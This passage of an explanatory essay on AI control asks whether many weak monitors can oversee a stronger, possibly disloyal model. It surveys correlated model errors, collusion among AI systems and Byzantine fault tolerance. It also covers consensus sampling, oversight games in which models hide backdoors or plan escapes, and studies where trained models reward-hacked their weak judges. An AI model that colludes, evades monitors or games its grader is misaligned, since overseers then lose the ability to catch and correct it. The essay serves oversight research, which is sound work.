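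The strong model would then have to find a harmful change that each monitor flags only 20% of the time, the same rate as for harmless changes. The monitors' sensitivity to that change is zero, and averaging more scores does not raise it. If the change looks more innocent than ordinary work, the sensitivity is negative, and each additional monitor makes the company more confident that the change is safe.

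## Do AI models fail independently of one another?

Extra monitors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, so shared errors limit how much any number of monitors can help. Several studies have measured how often AI models share errors. Monitors could also fail together because many of them are working against the company at once, which would be more worrying.

### Separate programmers, same faults

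Software engineers faced a similar question with N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which several people write the same program separately. A voting system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This works best if the programmers make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

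Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four of the 27 compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

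Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program but miss the ones that programs share. If so, developers who test their monitors and fix the obvious faults could end up with monitors that are each better but whose remaining errors are more alike.

Voting would still have cut failures by a factor of about 19. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would have failed together about 37 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about once. The main danger is therefore that an engineer who assumes independence will think the system is over thirty times as reliable as it is.

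The assumption that models fail independently is hard to check when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify it for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful change in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will miss the same change once in a million, and a company would need several million harmful test cases to confirm this.

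According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made this much cheaper. If one model writes all the versions, they will presumably share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

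| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

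Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. For voting, though, it makes little difference whether the models agree because of their training or because the question makes a wrong answer tempting.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement may not all have been error. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances at an interview.

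A monitor's verdict is often just "harmful" or "harmless". Two monitors that are both wrong then always give the same wrong answer, so what matters is whether they are wrong about the same changes. A measure called error consistency captures this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

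Suppose two monitors are each right 90% of the time. If they are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate monitors, k equals the error correlation, ρ. The second monitor is then wrong on 55% of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if they were independent.

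*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to questions with several possible answers. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that AI monitors also agree more as they become more skilled, mainly because they detect the same harmful cases, not because they share more errors.

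A monitor may also share errors with the model it is watching. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

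In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers. If a company monitors its strong model with a small model from the same family, the monitor may therefore tend to accept the strong model's mistakes as correct.

### Fifteen models take a law exam

The models in those two studies are now old. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test included 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

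| Method | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 is right | 98.4% |

A majority vote of fifteen independent models with this average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was less accurate, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to correlated errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

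Correlated errors explain why the vote's accuracy fell so far below 98%, but giving every model an equal vote also helped make it less accurate than the best model. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Eleven of the 15 were less accurate than the vote, so in a close decision they could easily outvote the best four.

Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as evidence that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer correctly and that voting fails to use it. This seems wrong, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what knowledge the models have.

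### When does mixing models help?

On the same exam, mixing models did help compared with picking one at random. A user who didn't know which model was best would have scored about ten percentage points higher on average by using the vote. The vote was still a bad choice compared with using the best model.

Similarly, in the COVID-19 forecasts, a combination of 28 models barely beat the best one but did far better than the middle-ranked one. Dudley and Eisenberg point out that nobody knows in advance which forecast will turn out best, so combining them is a kind of insurance. A combined forecast doesn't always rank first, however, and the one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for flu came second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

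Dudley and Eisenberg also found that the COVID-19 models fell into a few families. When they sorted a subset into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. Most teams used the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and each tried to make its own forecast as accurate as possible. Dudley and Eisenberg would instead reward each model for what it adds to the combined forecast, and merge similar models before combining the results so that a large family doesn't dominate. A company could similarly give five monitors built on one model a single vote between them.

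Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones that had already learned the task. The strong models improved more on tasks where their mistakes initially differed from their teachers'. A weak teacher can teach a strong model something new only where the teacher is right and the strong model is wrong.

As with the teams of Go programs, a company that knows which monitor is best should add a weaker one only if it catches things the best one misses.

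### Copies share their loyalties

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitors try to catch harmful changes. But a trusted model is only believed to be safe, and that belief could be wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain model would deliberately let harmful changes through.

If the company uses twenty copies of that model, there is still a 5% chance that all twenty are disloyal. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The company can give the copies different instructions, but if the model is disposed to ignore certain kinds of harm, the company has no good reason to expect any copy to be an exception.

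If the company uses twenty different models, each with an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 64%, but the chance that ten or more are disloyal is only about 1 in 90 million. Using different models instead of copies of one therefore makes it much more likely that the group includes a disloyal model, but much less likely that disloyal models control the group.

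Real models fall in between. Developers use similar data and training methods, so if a common method tends to produce disloyal models, it may do so at several companies. There is no equivalent of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards for measuring how often models are disloyal together, because a disloyal model might behave well on any test.

Another copy of the strong model is the worst choice of monitor in this respect. It is as capable as the model it monitors, but if that model is working against the company, the copy is too.

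### Stronger monitors are harder to trust

A company can narrow the capability gap by using stronger monitors, but it trusted the original ones largely because they were weak. Whether ability or trustworthiness matters more depends on how many monitors it uses. Suppose a weak model has a 1% chance of being disloyal and, if loyal, catches 20% of harmful changes. A stronger model has a 10% chance of being disloyal and, if loyal, catches 60%. Suppose also that a disloyal monitor never flags anything, that one flag is enough to hold a change, and that loyal copies of a model make independent mistakes.

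| Number of copies | Chance that the weak model's copies catch a harmful change | Chance that the stronger model's copies do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 5 | 67% | 89% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% |

One copy of the stronger model is far better than one copy of the weaker one, but with eleven or more copies, the weaker model does better. Extra copies make honest mistakes matter less, because one copy may catch what another missed, but disloyalty matters just as much because it affects every copy.

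This comparison favors the weak model too much, since copies of one model also share unintentional mistakes. A company might avoid both shared mistakes and shared disloyalty by using several weak models from different developers, if it can find enough that are good at the job.

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* examines a related trade-off with a simple model in which AIs of varying capability might each go out of control. The others can stop a rogue AI if their combined capability is greater than its own. If the group is only as capable as its best member, the others cannot stop the most capable AI. In that case, a larger group is more dangerous if stronger AIs are more likely to go rogue, because its most capable member tends to be stronger.

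Adding AIs helps if they can combine their abilities. In the post's model, M equally capable AIs count as M^(1−c) AIs, where c measures how much effectiveness they lose in working together. A hundred AIs count as a hundred if c = 0, ten if c = 0.5, and one if c = 1. The c = 0.5 case follows the same square-root rule as averaging the scores of independent monitors.

In the post's simulations, 200 AIs of similar capability nearly always kept the chance of a catastrophe to 1% or less. When their capabilities had spread further apart, the chance was still quite likely to exceed 10%. These results depend on guesses about how often AIs go rogue and how well they cooperate. The simulations also assume that the AIs go rogue independently, so the results don't apply to 200 copies of one AI.

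### Can diversity prevent collusion?

Even different models might cooperate against the people using them. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can prevent such collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. If so, a group of AI systems could be trustworthy even if no single member is. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

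| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| partial collusion is enough | one honest system can spoil it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| they can communicate freely | they can communicate only through limited channels |
| they interact repeatedly and can observe each other | each makes a single decision and sees little |
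| they all know that these conditions hold | they know little about their situation |

According to Drexler, the conditions on the right are practical, and developers have other reasons to want them. For example, developers would naturally ask several different systems for proposals, have other systems look for flaws, and use fixed models that don't remember earlier cases.

Twenty copies of one monitor meet some of these conditions but not the diversity condition. If each of twenty different monitors had a 10% chance of reporting honestly, and they decided independently, at least one would report honestly 88% of the time. Twenty copies that all decide alike would report honestly only 10% of the time. Such copies can coordinate without communicating, because each can expect the others to do what it does.

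The number of flags the company requires to hold a change also matters. If one flag is enough, the change gets through only if all twenty monitors do not flag it. If the company requires eleven flags, the change gets through even if only ten monitors do not flag it.

Critics object that very capable systems may not need any of the conditions on the left. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by informing on each other, they have a reason to find a way to cooperate, and less clever people cannot be confident they have ruled out every way. Each system might predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. Giving them different goals may not prevent this, since they can still all prefer a deal to being shut down.

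Defenders of Drexler's view reply that this assumes, without proving, that the systems have long-term goals that collusion would serve. A system that answers questions need not have such goals. If it does, keeping quiet is risky, because one honest report could lead developers to shut down every system that lied.

Neither side has shown that its conclusion holds in general. Drexler's argument seems much stronger for weak monitors than for the superintelligent systems it was meant for, since a model that struggles to follow a piece of code is unlikely to predict in detail what nineteen different models will do. This is another way that making monitors more capable may make them less trustworthy.

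### How many traitors can a group tolerate?

Computer scientists have studied how a group can function when some members are trying to disrupt it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) poses a problem in which generals camped around a city communicate by messenger. Some are traitors and may tell different generals different things. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, that plan must be the commander's.

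Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each loyal lieutenant tells the others what the commander ordered and then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, both loyal lieutenants hear "attack" from the commander and from each other, so they attack whatever the traitor tells them. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report their orders truthfully, so they end up with the same three messages and make the same decision.

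A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. A group of 20 can tolerate six traitors, which requires 19 members, but not seven, which requires 22. Lamport and colleagues also showed that this limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge.

The limit applies to monitors that have to reach a decision by talking to each other. A company can avoid it by having each monitor send its verdict to a simple program that counts the verdicts. If the loyal monitors never make mistakes, and the company holds back a change when at least ten of twenty monitors flag it, the group can tolerate nine traitors. Nine traitors can't produce ten false flags, and the eleven loyal monitors are enough to stop a harmful change. Real monitors also make honest mistakes, so the group would tolerate fewer traitors in practice.

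Relying on any of these limits requires some reason to believe that the number of traitors is small. Among twenty copies of one model, the number of traitors is likely to be either zero or twenty.

### Answers that several models would give

Counting flags works only if the loyal monitors can recognise harm, and some harm may be undetectable in the finished work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't depend on recognising harm. It uses the exact probability that a language model would have produced a given text, which a human author couldn't provide for their own writing.

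The company starts with k models and chooses a number s that it believes are safe, without having to know which ones. It also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. The program picks one of the k models at random and has it write an answer.
2. It asks every model how likely it would have been to write that exact answer.
3. It averages the s lowest probabilities, divides by the average of all k, and accepts the answer with a probability equal to the result.

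If the program rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer at all.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third writes a harmful program 90% of the time. Each safe model would write that program once in 100,000 tries. A randomly chosen model proposes it about 30% of the time. The method's chance of accepting it is the average of the two lowest probabilities, 1 in 100,000, divided by 30%, which is about 1 in 30,000. The chance that the program is both proposed and accepted in a round is therefore 30% of 1 in 30,000, or 1 in 100,000.

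That equals the chance that a safe model would have written it. The average over all the models cancels out because it appears in both the chance of a proposal and the divisor, so the disloyal model gains nothing by proposing its harmful program more often.

Over R rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In this example, the risk over ten rounds is at most 1 in 10,000. The guarantee holds for any set of answers that the safe models rarely give, so nobody has to define harm.

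This guarantee depends on how safe the safe models are. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai gave the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time. Multiplying that by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is nearly useless. The method is better suited to preventing things that a safe model would almost never do, such as planting a hidden weakness in code. Kalai also acknowledged not knowing how developers should obtain the safe models.

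### The price in abstentions

The method gives an answer only if the safe models are fairly likely to write the same thing. The overlap between two safe models is the sum, over every possible answer, of the lower of their two probabilities for that answer. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer.

With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 means that each round succeeds at least 10% of the time. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, and by then the limit on risk is 44 times the safe models' risk.

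Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 requests for pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third embedded an invisible, made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have produced a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never produced one. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four.

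Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was an easy one. Both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Different language models may overlap very little on long texts, just as two good programmers almost never write the same 200 lines. The method should work better for short answers with few possibilities, such as a monitor's verdict of "harmful" or "harmless".

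A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to reduce the number of abstentions. Its version keeps the rejected answers and, when the rounds run out, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the answers the models came closest to agreeing on. This makes the system more useful, but it sometimes returns an answer that the original method would have withheld.

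The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. If a company makes 10,000 requests a year, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Containing a model for a whole year therefore requires a much lower risk per request.

Using the method to contain one strong model with many weak ones has a more basic problem. If the strong model finds a brilliant solution that none of the weak models would have thought of, the weak models give it a very low probability, just as they would a harmful program. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the only model that finds such a solution could also be the malicious one. The method would protect the company from its strong model mostly by returning answers that the weak models could have written themselves.

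## What happens to oversight as the capability gap widens?

The benefit a company gets from twenty monitors depends on how good each one is, and a monitor may get worse at its job as the capability gap between it and the model it watches widens. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how fast this happens. They used their oversight games to give each model two ratings, one as the overseer and one as the overseen model, and plotted both against the model's general ability.

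The fourteen models' ratings for general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ranged from 1103 points, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT in early 2025. Even the best of these models is far behind today's, so the patterns matter more than the exact ratings.

### A curve with two plateaus

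More general ability doesn't always make a player better at a particular game. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so would a slightly cleverer toddler. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues therefore describe skill at a game, E, as a function of general ability, g, with three parts:

E = E₁ when g is below g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

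E = E₂ when g is above g₂.

A model with general ability below g₁ can't really play the game. Between g₁ and g₂, each additional point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game, and above g₂ further general ability adds none.

One test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can't reach 21 on the next turn and any number they add leaves the player able to. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 11, 6 or 1 can also always win. The models wrote programs to play the game. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

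If a weak monitor has already reached the upper plateau for some kind of check, a company can use it instead of a strong one without losing anything. The lower plateau is more worrying because a monitor there may have zero sensitivity, in which case adding copies of it would not help.

### Four games

In Mafia, five villagers try to find the one player who is secretly working against them. Each night the Mafia player removes a villager, and each day the survivors discuss and vote on whom to remove. The villagers win if they remove the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins if only one villager is left. Models with greater general ability were better at both roles, but the improvement was larger for the villagers, who are the overseers.

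In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and then a weaker judge picks an answer. Accuracy rose with more capable judges but not with more capable debaters. This makes sense, since a more persuasive model argues on both sides. On one of the four sets of questions, using a more capable model in either role improved accuracy little.

In Backdoor Code, the overseen model hides a flaw in a program that otherwise works, and the overseer decides whether the program has one. This was the only game in which the overseen model gained more from general ability than the overseer did. But stronger models were better only at producing flawed programs that still worked. Overseers were as likely to catch the flaws in those programs as in ones written by weaker models.

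In Wargames, one model plays an AI at a fictional company that tries to escape, another plays a monitor that tries to stop it, and a third narrates and decides at the end whether the AI got out. More generally capable models were better monitors but hardly better at escaping. Wargames is the weakest evidence of the four, because inventing an escape plan for a story is very different from carrying one out.

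| Game | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. All four estimates also come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the data, since the best and worst models were only 274 points apart.

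The figure for Mafia shows why that is risky. Villagers who removed someone at random each day would catch the Mafia player in 38% of games that start by day and 47% of games that start by night. (Engels and colleagues write that random players would almost never win, which seems wrong for this game.) So either a much stronger opponent can talk weak villagers into doing far worse than chance, or the straight lines don't hold at such a large capability gap.

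In three of the games, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they were watching, so oversight would get easier if both sides improved by the same amount. But it gets harder when the strong model improves and its monitors don't, which is likely if developers trust those monitors because they are weak.

None of this shows how much adding overseers helps. Mafia has five overseers against one opponent, but Engels and colleagues never varied the number of overseers. In Backdoor Code, each verdict was the majority of five answers from the same overseer, and they kept that number fixed too.

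### Overseeing in steps

Developers could bridge a large capability gap in stages instead of adding monitors. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a third once developers trust it, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It works only if every step succeeds, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, but the two are equally skilled at the oversight game. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The game then favours overseers, since an overseer would have a 400-point advantage over a model of its own general ability. If G is the general gap, D is the final model's lead over the first overseer at the game itself, and n is the number of equal steps, the chance of success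 is

p(n) = 1/(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^n.

In this example, G = 400 and D = 0.

| Number of steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's lead at the game | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier but require winning more of them. Two steps are best here, though only modestly better than one.

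Adding steps doesn't help if models of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game. In that case D = G = 400, and one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps both succeed 6% of the time. Each step succeeds less than half the time, so adding more can only lower the overall success rate.

If the game strongly favours overseers, the chance of failing at any step is small, and the total risk over n steps is roughly n times that chance. For a capability gap of G points, the risk is lowest when n is G·ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. A gap of 400 points needs only two or three steps.

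The success rates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps, so stepwise oversight doesn't improve on them. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond that range.

A company could combine extra monitors with extra steps. If adding monitors raised the chance of winning each of the two steps in the example from 76% to 90%, the chance of winning both would rise from 58% to 81%.

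The method also changes why developers trust the overseers. They can trust the first one because it is too weak to do much harm, but they have to trust each later one because the overseer before it found nothing wrong with it. If the first overseer clears a disloyal model, that model can approve everything after it. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent and acknowledge that real ones may not be.

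### The half-life of control

If overseers stop each attempt at serious harm with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that they stop k attempts in a row is p^k. This falls to one half when

k = ln(1/2)/ln(p).

For p = 0.99, the two logarithms are −0.693 and −0.01005, so k is about 69. A company that stops 99% of attempts has an even chance of stopping all of the first 69.

| Share of attempts that overseers stop | Attempts until the chance of having stopped them all is one half |
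|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Engels and colleagues multiply this number by the time between attempts to get the "half-life of control". With one attempt a week, 69 attempts would take about 16 months. Making attempts half as often doubles the half-life. Halving each attempt's chance of success also roughly doubles it, if that chance is small. For comparison, they cite an American safety standard that limits the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to 1 in 10,000 per year. At that rate, the half-life would be nearly 7,000 years.

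The calculation assumes that the company keeps using the model after catching it. If the company withdraws the model after the first confirmed catch, only the model's first attempt matters. But the company will presumably replace it with another model, which may also be disloyal. The half-life is then 69 disloyal models instead of 69 attempts, which would take much longer to reach.

### Weak judges and strong advisers

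Most experiments on weak overseers have them judge answers instead of catching an opponent. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers labelled by weaker ones and found that the strong models could become more accurate than the labels. Computer scientists have proved that debate can help a weak judge under idealised conditions, but early experiments gave mixed results.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. They also tested a single adviser that argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate as the advisers improved. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found that debate helped less when the judges could see all the evidence. Part of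 the benefit in the first study may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which does not help a monitor that can already read the whole program.

Human judges also tend to defer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

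Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic 2022 study, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They found that the teams probably did better partly because people knew some things the model didn't. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. A team can do well if people use their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's, but this strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the people know.

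Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is also 99% accurate, but has a hit rate of zero. As the model improves, this judge's accuracy rises even though the judge still catches no errors.

Weak AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), this error made up 60 to 65% of the mistakes of the three best small judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached. The drop averaged 20 points for open-source judges. For four of the six proprietary judges, the rate fell by 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given the explanations. A wider capability gap may worsen this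 problem in two ways, since a stronger adviser can presumably write more plausible explanations and a weaker judge may be less able to see through them.

### Does debate close the gap?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but a single adviser didn't help them.

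The results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48%, so reading the debate left it no more accurate than guessing. A wide capability gap might explain part of Gemma's drop, but not all of it, since people with no expertise in the topics improved.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker judge had to decide whether a strong model's solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle was correct. In some rounds the judge read only the strong model's defence of its solution. In others it also read a critique by a second copy of the strong model, which was free to agree or disagree.

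The critic helped in three of five pairings, when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges checked less once they had a critique to read. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one.

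Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser didn't provide as much benefit as a critic. This matters to anyone considering paying for more models, because a second model helped when its job was to look for mistakes but not when it was another advocate.

### How large is the gap now?

The same study makes it possible to put recent gaps into Elo terms. If each problem counts as an opponent, then solving it is a win. Under the Elo formula, a player's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) grow tenfold with every 400 points, so

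gap = 400 × log₁₀(stronger model's odds/weaker model's odds).

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the visual puzzles, or odds of 5 to 3. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7. The ratio of these odds is about 11.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 430 points.

| Stronger model and weaker judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Gap in Elo points | Change in judge's score with a critic |
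|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | about 430 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | about 230 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | about 95 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | about 70 | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | about 65 | +1.4 |

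The last column shows the change in a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic helped most in the two pairings with the widest capability gaps, perhaps because a much stronger critic can give the judge more information. But those were also the two pairings tested on puzzles, so the type of task may explain the difference instead.

These gaps are rough estimates because the conversion treats all problems in a set as equally hard, and they aren't on the same scale as Chatbot Arena's ratings. They do show that the gap between a leading model and a cheaper one can depend heavily on the task. If a company used Gemini 3 Flash to monitor Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap would be over 400 points on work like these puzzles, which under the Elo formula gives the weaker side about an 8% chance in an even game. The gap might be much smaller on easier work.

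Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the gap between today's cheapest and strongest models may well be wider.

### When a model trains against its judge

The gap can also grow during training, when developers often use one model to grade another's answers. The model being trained learns to get good grades. If the grader makes systematic mistakes, the model being trained may learn to exploit them instead of learning to answer correctly, a problem known as reward hacking.

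In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The model started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. Its grades kept rising, but it eventually began getting fewer answers right. Each grade was the average of eight separate votes by the judge, so in this case repeated voting didn't protect a weak overseer from a mistake it made every time.

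Adding a critic, a second copy of the model trained to argue against each solution, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked its answers against the correct ones. Reward hacking fooled weaker judges sooner, though another round of debate could make up for this.

The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, they grew longer, and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections.

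Judges can fail almost completely under this kind of pressure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that after 100 training steps, one judge accepted nearly every wrong answer from the model being trained, including 97% of the unfinished ones.

These results probably understate how well weak monitors would work in deployment. A model in training gets thousands of chances to learn what its judge misses, while a deployed model gets far fewer if the company doesn't tell it which of its actions the monitors flagged. But a company loses this advantage if it trains its strong model against the monitors it later relies on.

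### Failures that ability doesn't explain

A monitor can also miss things for reasons that have little to do with the capability gap. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine models act as monitors. They read conversations in which an AI assistant gave a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and had to decide whether the detail belonged to another customer.

If the other customer's address looks just as plausible, no monitor can tell from the conversation alone. Xu expresses this limit as

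best possible accuracy = 1/2 + T/2,

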